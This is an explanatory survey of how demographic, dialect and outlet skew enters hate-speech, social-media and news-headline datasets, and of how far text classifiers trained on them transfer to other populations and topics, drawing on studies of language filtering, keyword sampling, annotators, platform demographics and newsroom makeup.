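# Demographic and dialect skew in news-headline and social-media datasets, and how far text classifiers transfer to other populations

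## How a text classifier is built and whose choices enter it

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, companies to sort reviews into praise and complaint, and social-media platforms to find hateful posts. Developers usually build them by supervised learning, which *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as learning to map inputs to correct outputs from examples that already carry the correct output. For text, people called annotators supply those outputs by reading each example and choosing its category.

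A classifier's source population is the people whose text and labels were used to build it, and its target population is the people whose text it is later used on. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) drew this distinction in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* because the two often differ. For English classifiers, the source population leans towards the United States. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *HateDay* that most English hate speech datasets come from there.

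Concern about this mismatch is about a decade old. For *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) searched the main archive of papers on language technology for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results. They explained that researchers had mostly worked on newswire and novels, whose authors were remote from the research, whereas social-media text comes from living people whom the software can affect. They argued that every dataset carries traces of who wrote it, and that a model which treats all language as identical to its training sample will work worse for everyone else, a problem they called exclusion. *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021) later listed where such skew enters: the data, the annotation, the numerical representation of words, the model and the research design. *NLPositionality* (2023) adds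 the researchers' own backgrounds, which influence design choices that often go undocumented. By contrast, *On the Origins of Bias in NLP* (2023) traces these sources to causes outside the technology, including a lack of diversity and accountability, which would mean that repairing a dataset leaves the cause in place.

### From a post to a prediction

Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, quote this tweet: "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" The writer is bored, and their phone is about to run out of power. "Den" (then) and "finna" (about to) are features of African American English, which many African Americans speak and which has its own grammar.

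The writers are the first people to shape a dataset. A collection drawn from a platform can include only people who use it, and those who post more appear more often. In extreme cases, a few accounts can supply nearly all the examples in a category. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used collection of racist and sexist tweets and found that one account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can score well on such data by recognising one person's style. In news datasets the writers are journalists, and Hovy and Prabhumoye describe those in the older newspaper collections as typically white, middle-aged, educated, upper-middle-class men.

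The platform makes the next choices, since it publishes the post and may later remove it. Editors play a similar role for headlines. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) analyzes all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, each saved ten minutes after posting. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, some because users had deleted them. Scams and adult content disappeared far more often. A researcher who collected the same day's tweets the following spring would therefore have been missing more of some kinds of text than others. Platforms also restrict researchers' access to data, so most studies use convenience samples.

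When researchers then select which texts to keep, many begin by using software to discard everything that is not in English. A popular language-identification program classified the phone tweet as Danish, with more than 99.9% confidence. Blodgett and O'Connor also tested the 2013 version of Twitter's own detector on tweets of five words or fewer. It recognised as English 73.7% of the tweets whose vocabulary was associated with white neighbourhoods and 54.0% of those whose vocabulary was associated with African American ones. Filtering with this detector would therefore lower the ratio of the second group's short tweets to the first group's by 27%. The gap shrank quickly as tweets got longer and reversed above fifteen words.

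Hateful posts are rare, so researchers also search for them, and the search method determines which posts they find. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started from a list of words that internet users had reported as hateful. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used those words, downloaded the users' 85.4 million tweets and drew 25,000 that contained a listed word. This search would probably miss the phone tweet, which contains no slur. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, sampled mostly at random. They removed spam, retweets and anything Twitter's language detector did not classify as English from 32 million streamed tweets. They then drew 70,000 at random and added 10,000 that combined strongly negative wording with at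 least one offensive word.

The keywords used to collect training data can lead a classifier to associate a harmless topic with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues examined a dataset whose keyword searches had brought in many sexist remarks about women as football commentators but few ordinary remarks about football. When they trained a classifier on it and ran it on 500 new tweets mentioning football or sport, it flagged 70% as abusive, although at most 5% were.

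Annotators then label the tweets. Founta and colleagues first offered them seven labels, saw which ones they confused, and reduced the set to abusive, hateful, spam and normal. Five people judged each tweet, at a starting rate of five cents for ten tweets. Two thirds of the annotators were men, 48% came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States. Annotators who know the word "finna" would immediately mark the phone tweet as normal, but others would have to guess. The rule for combining votes also affects the labels. Davidson and colleagues used the majority choice among three or more crowd workers, which made 5% of their tweets hate speech; requiring unanimity would have reduced that to 1.3%. Their annotators also tended to label racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, and a model trained on those labels will make the same distinction.

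Last, the model learns. Naive Bayes is an old method and an easy one to follow. For each category *c* the program multiplies the category's overall frequency by the frequency of each of the post's words within that category, and it picks the category with the highest result:

score(*c*) = P(*c*) × P(word 1 | *c*) × P(word 2 | *c*) × …

Each of these probabilities is calculated from counts of the labelled examples, so the annotators' decisions directly affect it. The program skips words that were not in its training data. If a language filter had removed posts like the phone tweet from that data, the program might have no probabilities for "af", "den" or "finna". It would then have to classify the tweet using "bored", "my", "phone" and "die", the last of which also occurs in threats.

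Ross (2025), in a University of Edinburgh lecture, lists current alternatives to Naive Bayes, including pretrained language models. In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of unlabelled text so that it learns general patterns of the language. In fine-tuning, they train it further on labelled examples of one task. In zero-shot use, they give a general model written instructions instead of labelled examples. Pretraining helps with rare words, but it also brings in text by many more writers, whom nobody has counted. Fine-tuning often reuses old labels. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, includes a model fine-tuned on the Davidson tweets, with "offensive" and "neither" merged into one non-hateful category. The 2017 word list and its crowd workers therefore influenced a later classifier with different categories.

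### Counting errors

In a held-out test, developers set some labelled examples aside, train the classifier on the rest, and compare its answers on the held-out examples with their labels. They usually pick the held-out examples at random from the same collection, so the test covers only the source population.

The table shows invented results for 10,100 posts, 100 of them hateful. The harmless posts come from two groups of writers, A and B.

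| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless, group A | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Harmless, group B | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| All posts | 610 | 9,490 | 10,100 |

Prevalence is the share of all posts that are hateful, here 100 of 10,100, or about 1%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the program flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 60 of 610, or just under 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the program wrongly flags, here 550 of 10,000, or 5.5%. Accuracy is the share of all posts that the program classifies correctly, here 94%, which is lower than the 99% that a program would reach by never flagging anything.

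Precision depends heavily on prevalence. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows this with twenty cases, holding recall at 0.6 and the false positive rate at 0.4. With ten positive cases and ten negative, precision is 0.6; with five positive and fifteen negative, it falls to 0.33. The invented classifier's precision would fall further. It would be 92% if half of all posts were hateful, but about 3% if 0.29% were, which is the share of hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues found in 2026, averaged over eight languages. The research collections that Wiegand and colleagues compared contain between 9.6% and 58.1% abusive text, so precision measured on them overstates how precise a classifier would be on a live platform.

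Most classifiers give each post a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a post is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall, covers all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the prevalence. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues report an average precision of 9.4% on randomly drawn tweets and 40% on academic datasets. Part of that gap is probably due to prevalence, because even a random ranking scores higher on a dataset with more hate in it. With an average prevalence of 0.7%, 9.4% is still far better than chance. According to the 2026 study, a weak classifier can still help human reviewers find hateful tweets, because about half of them were in the top 3.2% of scores.

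A good overall score can also hide a bad result for one category or group. Davidson and colleagues' classifier had an overall precision of 0.91, but for hate speech, the category it was built to find, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61. The overall figure mostly reflected performance on the other categories, which were much larger.

The same thing happens with groups of people. In the table, group A wrote 90% of the harmless posts and has a false positive rate of 5%. Group B wrote 10% and has a rate of 10%. The overall rate is the weighted average, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%, which is close to group A's rate even though the program wrongly flags group B twice as often. If group B's rate doubled to 20%, the overall rate would rise only to 6.5%. To find the difference, a tester has to calculate each group's rate separately, but few datasets record which group wrote each post.

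### Three questions that need separate answers

Shah and colleagues distinguish three problems that discussions of biased classifiers often conflate. Selection bias occurs when the data do not mirror the population, label bias when the labels do not reflect that population's judgement, and error disparity when errors fall unevenly across it. Any one of these can occur without the other two.

Whether data mirror a population depends on which population one means. A sample is representative if every member of a named population had a known chance of inclusion. The random tweets in *HateDay* represent one day's original tweets in each language, not the speakers of that language, most of whom posted nothing that day. Data that do not mirror a population can also be harmless. Suppose developers take half of their training posts from a group that makes up a tenth of users, so that the classifier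 has enough examples of that group's usage. The sample is out of proportion, but the labels may be right and error rates may be similar across groups. Hovy and Spruit suggest a similar adjustment, cutting back the over-represented group in training data.

Labels can be wrong even when the sample represents the population perfectly. For example, if groups A and B on a platform both swear freely without offending anyone, but annotators from elsewhere mark all swearing as abusive, the resulting classifier will flag both groups equally often, and wrongly by the standards of the people it serves. A held-out test will not reveal the error, because the same annotators labeled the test data. Deciding whose standard to use is also difficult. Shah and colleagues measure label bias against an "ideal distribution" of labels but concede that people may not agree on one, and Hovy and Prabhumoye point out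 that careful, well-informed annotators can disagree systematically without either side being mistaken.

A classifier can make more errors on one group than another even when the sample represents the groups proportionally and every label is correct. Suppose a word appears only in 80 abusive posts by group A and 20 harmless posts by group B. A classifier that uses only single words makes the fewest errors by flagging every post with that word, but all 20 errors affect group B. Collecting more posts from group B could make the harmless uses more common than the abusive ones, but the classifier would then miss the 80 abusive posts. It needs the surrounding words to distinguish the two uses.

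## Who writes the social-media posts in research datasets

The same posts can represent one population well and another badly. An English dataset drawn from a platform involves four populations, each inside the one before: people who speak English, speakers who use social media, users of that platform, and the authors of the posts in the dataset. At each narrowing some groups shrink more than others. For two groups, A and B, the effect is:

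ratio of A to B afterwards = ratio of A to B before × (share of A that remains ÷ share of B that remains)

Filtering short tweets with Twitter's language detector would multiply the ratio of tweets from African American neighbourhoods to tweets from white neighbourhoods by 0.73. The effects of successive selection steps multiply. If members of group A are half as likely as members of group B to join a platform, and those who join are half as likely to post as group B members who join, the ratio of A to B among authors is a quarter of the ratio in the population.

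### Who uses each platform

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026 which platforms they ever use. Pew recruits people through a sample of home addresses, which, according to its *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. The table shows the percentage of each group that uses X (called Twitter until 2023) and three other platforms.

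| | X | Reddit | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18 | 25 | 70 | 84 |
| Aged 18–29 | 31 | 40 | 69 | 95 |
| Aged 65 and over | 7 | 6 | 59 | 65 |
| White | 16 | 25 | 71 | 83 |
| Black | 25 | 26 | 68 | 84 |
| Hispanic | 20 | 19 | 70 | 85 |
| Asian | 27 | 43 | 70 | 95 |
| High school or less | 14 | 12 | 67 | 77 |
| College graduate | 22 | 36 | 70 | 90 |

Of the four platforms, Facebook has the users who come closest to a cross-section of American adults. Hate speech researchers have relied mostly on Twitter, which fewer than one in five adults now uses. Adults under 30 are more than four times as likely to use Twitter as those aged 65 and over. College graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people who did not go beyond high school.

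Black adults are more likely than white adults to use X (formerly Twitter). If a Twitter dataset contains little African American English, a later step in building the dataset, such as language filtering, is therefore a more likely explanation than low use of the platform among Black adults.

Which adults use social media at all is also changing. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared two national election surveys. The share of people using none of the main platforms rose by about 12 percentage points among those 65 and over and by about 7 points among those under 30.

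### Who writes most of the posts

Many social-media users hardly ever post. For Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, researchers followed 917 public accounts belonging to survey respondents for three months in 2021. The most active quarter produced 97% of the tweets. Their median was 65 a month, and the median for everyone else was zero. On Reddit, 20% of the people who comment in a given month write 84% of the comments, and about half of all commenters write just one, according to *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025). The top quarter of American TikTok users post 98% of the public videos, according to Axios' *Only half of TikTok users actually post on the platform, report finds* (2024).

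Drawing posts at random therefore samples users in proportion to how much they post, so the sample can represent the platform's posts but not its users. Of 100 random tweets by the Americans in Pew's study, about three would have come from the least active three quarters of users. Among heavy tweeters, whom Pew defined as people averaging at least 20 tweets a month, 44% were under 30, compared with 20% of lighter users. The two groups looked fairly similar in other basic characteristics, so sampling by post mostly adds to the platform's existing age skew.

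Searching for abusive posts can concentrate authorship much further. In the collection where one account wrote nearly all the racist tweets, Wiegand and colleagues found that two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. They suggest limiting the number of posts per author, which would also make a sample more representative of users.

### Which countries the authors live in

Pew's figures cover only the United States. To find out which countries' speakers appear in hate speech research, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, looked for datasets in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They found 143 candidates and kept the 75 that dealt specifically with hate speech, had documentation and were obtainable. Of these, 29 (39%) were in English, and they held 41% of all the labelled posts. English accounted for every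 dataset in the eight languages in 2016, but its share has fallen steadily since, as researchers built more datasets in other languages, especially Arabic.

A count by language treats all English speakers alike, so Tonneau and colleagues next tried to locate the authors. Dataset creators usually withhold locations to protect privacy, but many keep each tweet's ID. The team obtained these IDs for nine of the fifteen English datasets that used Twitter. They then retrieved any coordinates attached to each tweet, and the location in its author's profile, through Twitter's API. They took the country from the coordinates if there were any, and otherwise used Google's geocoding service to convert the profile text into a country where possible. One team member checked 50 of the English conversions, and 92% were right.

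They compared the resulting mix of countries with those of three other groups, which correspond roughly to the wider populations above. For Twitter users, they took everyone who tweeted in English on the day in September 2022 that *HateDay* samples. For social-media users, they took the English-speaking audience that Facebook's advertising tool reports for Facebook and Instagram in each country. For speakers, they used national counts of people with English as a first or second language.

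Most people who wrote the dataset posts lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Those two countries, Canada and Australia were overrepresented compared with both the Facebook audience and the full population of speakers, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented.

Much of this skew comes from Twitter itself. Across countries, the share of dataset authors and the share of Twitter's English-language users had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. Yet Tonneau and colleagues also report large gaps between the two sets of shares. A correlation can be high despite such gaps because it measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal, and one very large country can dominate it. For example, if a platform had 50% of its users in one country, 20% in a second and 10% in each of three more, and a dataset drew 80%, 11%, 3%, 3% and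 3% of its authors from those countries, the correlation would be 0.99, even though each of the three smallest countries would have a share 70% lower in the dataset than on the platform. So even with a correlation of 0.99, the way the datasets were sampled may have added a good deal to the skew that came from Twitter.

The same correlation was only 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic, mainly because researchers had deliberately chosen a country. One team searched for Chilean slang, for example, and another for users in Jordanian cities. Creators of English datasets almost never mentioned a country focus and, leaving aside datasets of invented posts, none stated where both the posts and the annotators came from. For about two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets, the creators gave both origins, and these at least partly matched.

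The evidence on location is limited in places. The team could assign a country to only 50,116 English tweets, or 8% of the posts in the English datasets they surveyed. Twitter returned no location for 59% of the tweets whose IDs they had, because the tweet was gone or its author had given no location. The nine datasets do not include the Davidson and Founta collections, and one of the nine contains 100,000 English tweets, so it probably has a large effect on the result. People in some countries may also be more willing to state where they live, which affects the comparisons with Facebook's audience and with all speakers more than the comparison with Twitter's users, whose countries come from the same kind of information. The team did not measure the skew on Reddit or other sources but expects it to be similar.

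### Location tags and search words

Researchers who need to know where a post came from often keep only geotagged posts, to which the user has attached a place or exact coordinates. Huang and Carley (2019), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter*, collected 41 billion tweets from 20 million users and found that 2.31% of the tweets were geotagged. About a quarter of the users had tagged at least one tweet, but the share was under 3% among users writing in Korean and more than 40% among those writing in Indonesian. By the formula above, keeping only people who tag would multiply the ratio of Indonesian-language to Korean-language users by more than thirteen.

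In *Population Bias in Geotagged Tweets*, Malik, Lamba and colleagues (2015) assigned 2.6 million US Twitter users who tagged their tweets with coordinates to census neighbourhoods. After controlling for other factors, they found that the number of residents in a neighbourhood had no effect on the number of these users, whereas a random sample of the population would include more people from neighbourhoods with more residents. There were more of these users in neighbourhoods that were urban, richer, younger, on a coast or further east, and in those with more Asian, Black or Hispanic residents. These findings describe neighbourhoods, so they do not show that the users themselves were rich or Black.

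Location tagging also affects the language in a sample. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (Pavalanathan and Eisenstein, 2015) compared tweets that carried coordinates with tweets from users who had named a city in their profile, in the ten largest American metropolitan areas. Based on age and sex estimated from first names, users in the geotagged sample were about two years younger on average, and 51.5% were women, against 49.3% in the profile sample. They used distinctive local words outside the standard language, such as regional slang, 3.9 times per 10,000 words, against 2.6 times in the profile sample. The extra slang may be useful for studying dialect, but geotagged tweets would overstate how common it is on Twitter as a whole.

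Collecting tweets by search word causes a different skew, but it saves annotators a great deal of work. Founta and colleagues estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, so annotators would have to read about 33,000 to a million random tweets to find 1,000 abusive ones. One early and widely used collection began with seventeen search terms. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) point out in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that most of the tweets labelled sexist in that collection were about a single Australian television show.

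The same paper shows how a keyword search can select by dialect. Davidson and his co-authors compared tweets by American users whose language closely matched that of Black neighbourhoods with tweets by users whose language matched that of white ones. A variant spelling of a racial slur, which speakers often use harmlessly, appeared in about 2.25% of the first set and 0.15% of the second. Searching for that spelling would multiply the ratio of the first set to the second by fifteen. Searching for a common sexist insult would multiply it by 3.4. Keyword sampling can therefore add a great deal of African American English to a dataset, whereas a language filter removes it. But every tweet added this way contains a word that an outsider may read as abuse.

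In *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) reviewed 63 training datasets and called nearly all of them "radically unrepresentative". They noted that researchers had sampled more from far-right communities than from far-left ones, so classifiers partly learn to recognise right-wing styles of writing. A short collection period, especially around one event, also narrows a sample.

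Purely random sampling would avoid these skews, but few projects have the resources for it, so several teams have combined the two methods, as Founta and colleagues did. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) instead uses pooling, a method from search-engine testing. Several programs each select posts that may be hateful, and annotators label them. The sample then doesn't depend on a single word list, but it will still lack any kind of hatred that every program misses.

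### Old samples of a changed platform

In 2023 Twitter ended the free access through which researchers had collected most of this material. This also affected existing datasets, because many teams had published only tweet IDs, and anyone who wanted the text had to download it from Twitter. These datasets had always shrunk as tweets were deleted, and now a new team would also have to pay to download what remained. Reusing a dataset whose text was saved years ago is far cheaper, so collections from the 2010s remain in use as training and test data.

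The people who post on Twitter, now X, have changed. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans told Pew that they used it. The figures were 19% and 24% in 2025, and 19% and 20% in 2026. The change among posts was much larger. Törnberg weighted voters by how often they said they posted about politics. On that measure, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in 2020, but Republicans had a modest lead by 2024, even though Democrats were still slightly ahead among users. The estimate relies on self-reports and on rough numerical values for answers such as "multiple times per day", but these are unlikely to account for a swing of about 50 points. A random sample of political tweets from 2020 would therefore poorly represent the platform in 2024.

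### One sample, two uses

Even a current, random sample of a platform's posts can be unsuitable for studying a small group of its users. If 1% of the platform's English posts come from Nigeria and 1% of posts everywhere are hateful, a random sample of 10,000 English posts will include about 100 from Nigeria, of which about one will be hateful. The sample is still representative for the platform's moderators, who can use it to estimate error rates across all English posts.

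A Nigerian newspaper that wanted to moderate its readers' comments could learn almost nothing from the same sample. Tonneau and colleagues note that the Fulani, an ethnic group, are an important target of online hate in Nigeria but not in the United States or the United Kingdom, and one hateful post cannot show whether a classifier recognises attacks on them.

The moderators also have some reason to worry, because with so few Nigerian posts, the overall false positive rate would barely rise even if the rate for Nigerians were much higher. The researcher could instead draw 5,000 posts from Nigeria and 5,000 from elsewhere, measure the false positive rate in each group, and weight the two rates by 1% and 99% to estimate the rate for the whole platform. The Nigerian half would contain about 50 hateful posts, enough for a rough estimate of recall.

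Weighting cannot make up for the absence of Nigerians who are not on the platform, because they have no posts there to weight. This doesn't matter for moderating the platform, since the classifier only has to judge users' posts. A classifier meant for Nigerians in general would also need text that non-users write elsewhere.

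## Whose news and whose readings are in headline datasets

Far fewer people write news headlines than social-media posts. *Diversity in Journalism* (Spilsbury, 2025) puts the number of journalists in the United Kingdom in 2024 at about 74,000, including some who work in public relations. Editors also edit headlines to fit a house style for spelling, grammar and tone, so a headline rarely shows how its author speaks.

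Misra (2022), in *News Headlines Dataset For Sarcasm Detection*, considers this uniformity an advantage over tweets, since professionals write headlines without misspellings or informal usage. Word2vec, a widely used table of numerical word representations, lacked 23% of the words in Misra's headlines and 36% of those in a collection of tweets. Headlines are therefore easier for a program to learn from, but they will probably never contain words like "finna" or "den".

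Headlines also leave out whatever editors expect their readers to know. "Ex-Friend of Robert Durst Testifies Against Him in Advance of Murder Trial" means little to someone who has never heard of Durst, an American property heir. The headline comes from *The MediaSpin Dataset* (Verma and Jaidka, 2024), which pairs headlines with the versions that replaced them after publication and labels each change for 13 types of media bias. When two members of the team checked a sample of the labels, agreement was 100% for sensationalism, which is usually visible in the wording, and 75% for unsubstantiated claims, which often require outside knowledge to identify.

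### The outlets behind four collections

*News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022) contains headlines from HuffPost, an American news site, collected to train programs that sort news by subject. The sarcasm dataset combines some of these headlines with others from The Onion, an American satirical publication. *NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) contains whole articles with their headlines, collected for research on misinformation. The table compares these three collections with MediaSpin.

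| Collection | Size | Outlets | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost categories | 210,294 headlines | HuffPost | HuffPost's own sections |
| Sarcasm | 28,619 headlines | The Onion 48%, HuffPost 52% | The outlet that published the headline |
| NELA-GT-2022 | 1,778,361 articles | 361 English-language outlets from various countries, some unknown | A website that rates news outlets |
| MediaSpin | 78,910 pairs of headlines | Washington Post 76%, Reuters 15%, Fox News 6%, New York Times 3%, Rebel 0.1% | GPT-3.5, a language model |

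Misra chose HuffPost because it had a large archive, recorded each article's date and section, and offered text that a program could extract cleanly. HuffPost stopped maintaining the full archive in 2018, so about 200,000 of the headlines date from May 2018 or earlier and only about 10,000 from later. Researchers still use the headlines. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) restricts its analysis to the years up to 2018 because of this drop, and *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) takes 5,000 of its 16,000 training examples from HuffPost.

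The categories are also HuffPost's own, including "Latino Voices", "Politics" and "World News". Misra dropped every section with fewer than 1,000 articles. An Indian newspaper would file a report on an Indian state election under politics, but a classifier trained on these headlines might well label it world news.

The sarcasm dataset labels every Onion headline as sarcastic and every HuffPost headline as sincere. Misra argues that these labels are cleaner than those based on tweet hashtags such as "#sarcasm", because The Onion publishes only satire. But a classifier can score well by learning to recognise The Onion's house style, and a held-out test from the same two outlets would not reveal this. Headlines from a satirical site in another country would be a better test.

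NELA-GT covers many more outlets, but the way its compilers found them favours outlets similar to those already on the list. For the first edition, *NELA-GT-2018*, Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) started with mainstream outlets and others known from earlier studies or prominent cases of false news. They then searched Google for the titles of articles they already had and added outlets that appeared in the results. They left out small local news sources.

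Nørregaard and colleagues labelled their sources using ratings from eight organisations and websites, but found no ratings for 40 of the 194, including the Manchester Evening News and the UK feeds of the BBC, the Guardian and HuffPost. Training a classifier only on the rated sources would therefore exclude a good deal of British news. *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021) added 258 sources, mostly conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, and switched to a single rating website, Media Bias/Fact Check.

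Each NELA-GT article gets its outlet's rating. Nørregaard and colleagues defend this method by arguing that experts take so long to check individual articles that the news is old by the time they finish. But the method mislabels accurate articles from unreliable outlets, and a classifier may learn to recognise outlets instead of falsehoods.

MediaSpin contains far more about some countries than others. Editors added or removed a reference to the United States 9,876 times, nearly eight times as often as one to China. Verma and Jaidka also report that editors tend to add the names of powerful countries and remove those of smaller ones, and they give the United States the highest score for being added. This finding is weaker than the high score makes it appear, because only 51% of the changes involving the United States were additions (5,025, against 4,851 removals). The score is high because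 the formula gives more weight to countries that appear often. Verma and Jaidka caution that the dataset reflects English-language Western media and that editors elsewhere may follow different norms.

### Who works in newsrooms

Nobody has a complete, current count of who works in American newsrooms. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *America Knows Less About Itself* (2026), the industry's main diversity survey last ran in 2019, and the association behind it disbanded in 2024. The American Press Institute has since acquired the survey but is still looking for funding to restart it.

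The older figures show slow change. The American Press Institute's *From ASNE to API* reports that people of colour made up 11.4% of newsroom employees in 1997 and 16.6% in 2017. *Whiplash from the backlash*, from Investigative Reporters and Editors, puts the survey's last count at about 22%. But only 17% of newsrooms responded in 2018, so part of any change could come from which ones chose to answer. A 2022 Pew survey, cited by CJR, found that 76% of journalists were white, compared with about 58% of Americans.

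More recent figures are available for broadcasters. RTDNA's *Representation increases for people of color, women in TV news* (2025) reports that minorities held 28.1% of jobs in television news and women held 44.5%. For radio, RBR's *RTDNA* gives a minority share of 25.4% of news staff in large markets and 2.2% in small ones.

In the United Kingdom, journalists differ from other workers much more in education and class than in ethnicity. Spilsbury reports that 93% of journalists have a qualification above school level, compared with 51% of all workers, and that 61% had a parent in one of the three highest occupational groups, compared with 43%. By ethnicity, 86% of journalists and 83% of workers are white. Spilsbury warns that the sample of journalists is small and that journalists are concentrated in London and other cities, where more people belong to ethnic minorities.

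A 2023 survey of 1,130 British journalists suggests a larger ethnic gap. Lacroix reports for City St George's, University of London, that 4% of them were Black or Asian, compared with 13% of the population. The two surveys group people differently, and Spilsbury compares journalists with workers rather than the whole population. In Canada, the 2025 survey by the Canadian Association of Journalists (CAJ) found that white people were overrepresented among supervisors and newsroom leaders. Among other full-time journalists, most groups' shares were close to their shares of the population.

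House style hides much of how journalists speak, so the makeup of a newsroom probably affects headlines mainly through the choice of stories. CJR's *The Washington Post Gave Up on Diverse Coverage Well Before Layoffs* (2026) describes a January 2025 meeting where Amber Ferguson, a Black reporter, proposed a story on how tariffs would raise the price of hair extensions. By Ferguson's account, the editor asked for something "that a lot of people use" and suggested Korean skin care. Datasets of Post headlines leave out stories like this one, which the paper never ran.

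The Post supplied three quarters of MediaSpin's headlines. In February 2026 it laid off nearly half its newsroom, including 45% of its union's Black members, 50% of the Hispanic members and 37% of the white members. Most of MediaSpin's headlines therefore come from a newsroom whose size and makeup have since changed.

### How eighty Americans read the news

Some datasets also record how readers interpret headlines. For *Misinfo Reaction Frames*, Gabriel, Hallinan and colleagues (2021) collected 25,164 headlines: 12,733 about climate change, 11,757 about Covid-19 and 674 about cancer. They asked crowd workers whether each headline looked like real news or misinformation, what its writer was implying, and how readers would feel and act after reading it. For a headline about Thai police arresting a cat for breaking a curfew, one annotator thought the writer was implying that governments are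 "ludicrous and obtuse", and expected readers to feel disbelief.

Many of the texts in Gabriel and colleagues' dataset were not newspaper headlines. The reliable texts came largely from NELA-GT, a science news site and nine trusted health sources. The false claims about Covid-19 came mainly from an international database of fact-checkers' summaries of social-media posts, altered images and articles, which included English translations of claims that had circulated in other languages. A classifier trained on this mixture could therefore do fairly well by learning to distinguish newsroom headlines from fact-checkers' summaries.

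The team admitted only annotators in the United States who had completed at least 5,000 tasks on the platform with a 99% approval rate, then removed anyone who identified real news and misinformation correctly less than 70% of the time. This left 80 people. Among the 63 who gave their ethnicity, 82.5% were White. The percentages work out to 52 White people, six Black, four Asian or Pacific Islander and one Hispanic or Latino. About 74% of the annotators had a college degree or higher, and 88% were between 25 and 54. The news sources they named most often were the New York Times, CNN, Twitter and the Washington Post.

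The form asked annotators how likely "you" would be to read or share the article, but asked them to predict what "readers" would feel and do, so not every answer reports the annotator's own reaction. Annotators also had to replace specific names with general ones, such as "government organization" for the CDC, the American public health agency. This removes a distinction that could matter a great deal, because someone may distrust one agency and trust another.

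When an annotator left a reaction blank, the team filled it in with one chosen at random from a short list that matched the annotator's other answers. For an article that the annotator considered false and was unlikely to share, the list included "feel lied to" and "fact-check this article". A model trained on this dataset learns mainly how a small group of well-informed, mostly white Americans expected other people to react.

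Gabriel and colleagues see the annotators' knowledge as a potential strength. If people who are good at spotting misinformation still believe a false headline, it must be unusually convincing, and fact-checkers would want to know about it. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find the most deceptive claims, but less so if the aim is to find which claims mislead the public, because the 70% rule excluded the people misled most often. A false headline that fooled half the population but none of the 80 annotators would look harmless. Gabriel and colleagues also acknowledge that people in other cultures might interpret headlines differently, and advise against generalising from their annotators' beliefs.

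The team recruited from the same pool to test a possible use for the model. Workers rated how trustworthy a headline was, read a machine-written explanation of what its writer was implying, and then rated it again. With one of three models, trust tended to move in the right direction, though the correlation was only 0.24, and with the other two the correlation was close to zero. The study did not include less-informed readers, who might need such explanations more.

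### A new topic with the same readers

Gabriel and colleagues used the cancer headlines to find out whether a model trained on Covid-19 and climate news would work on another subject. They measured its success with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-2 large, a language model released in 2019, scored 43.5 out of 100 on cancer headlines after training only on the other two subjects. Further training on 574 cancer headlines raised the score to 87.0. Each score is the average of the F1 for real news and the F1 for misinformation.

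The test contained only 100 headlines, so an accuracy of 87% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The team also reported a single training run for each model. The improvement is still far too large to be explained by which headlines happened to be in the test.

Another experiment helps explain the low first score. The team identified the 100 most characteristic phrases of Covid-19 news and of climate news, hid them in the training headlines and trained the model a little more. GPT-2 large then reached 66.0 on cancer without any cancer examples. Before that, it had apparently relied heavily on the vocabulary of the first two subjects, which helped little with cancer.

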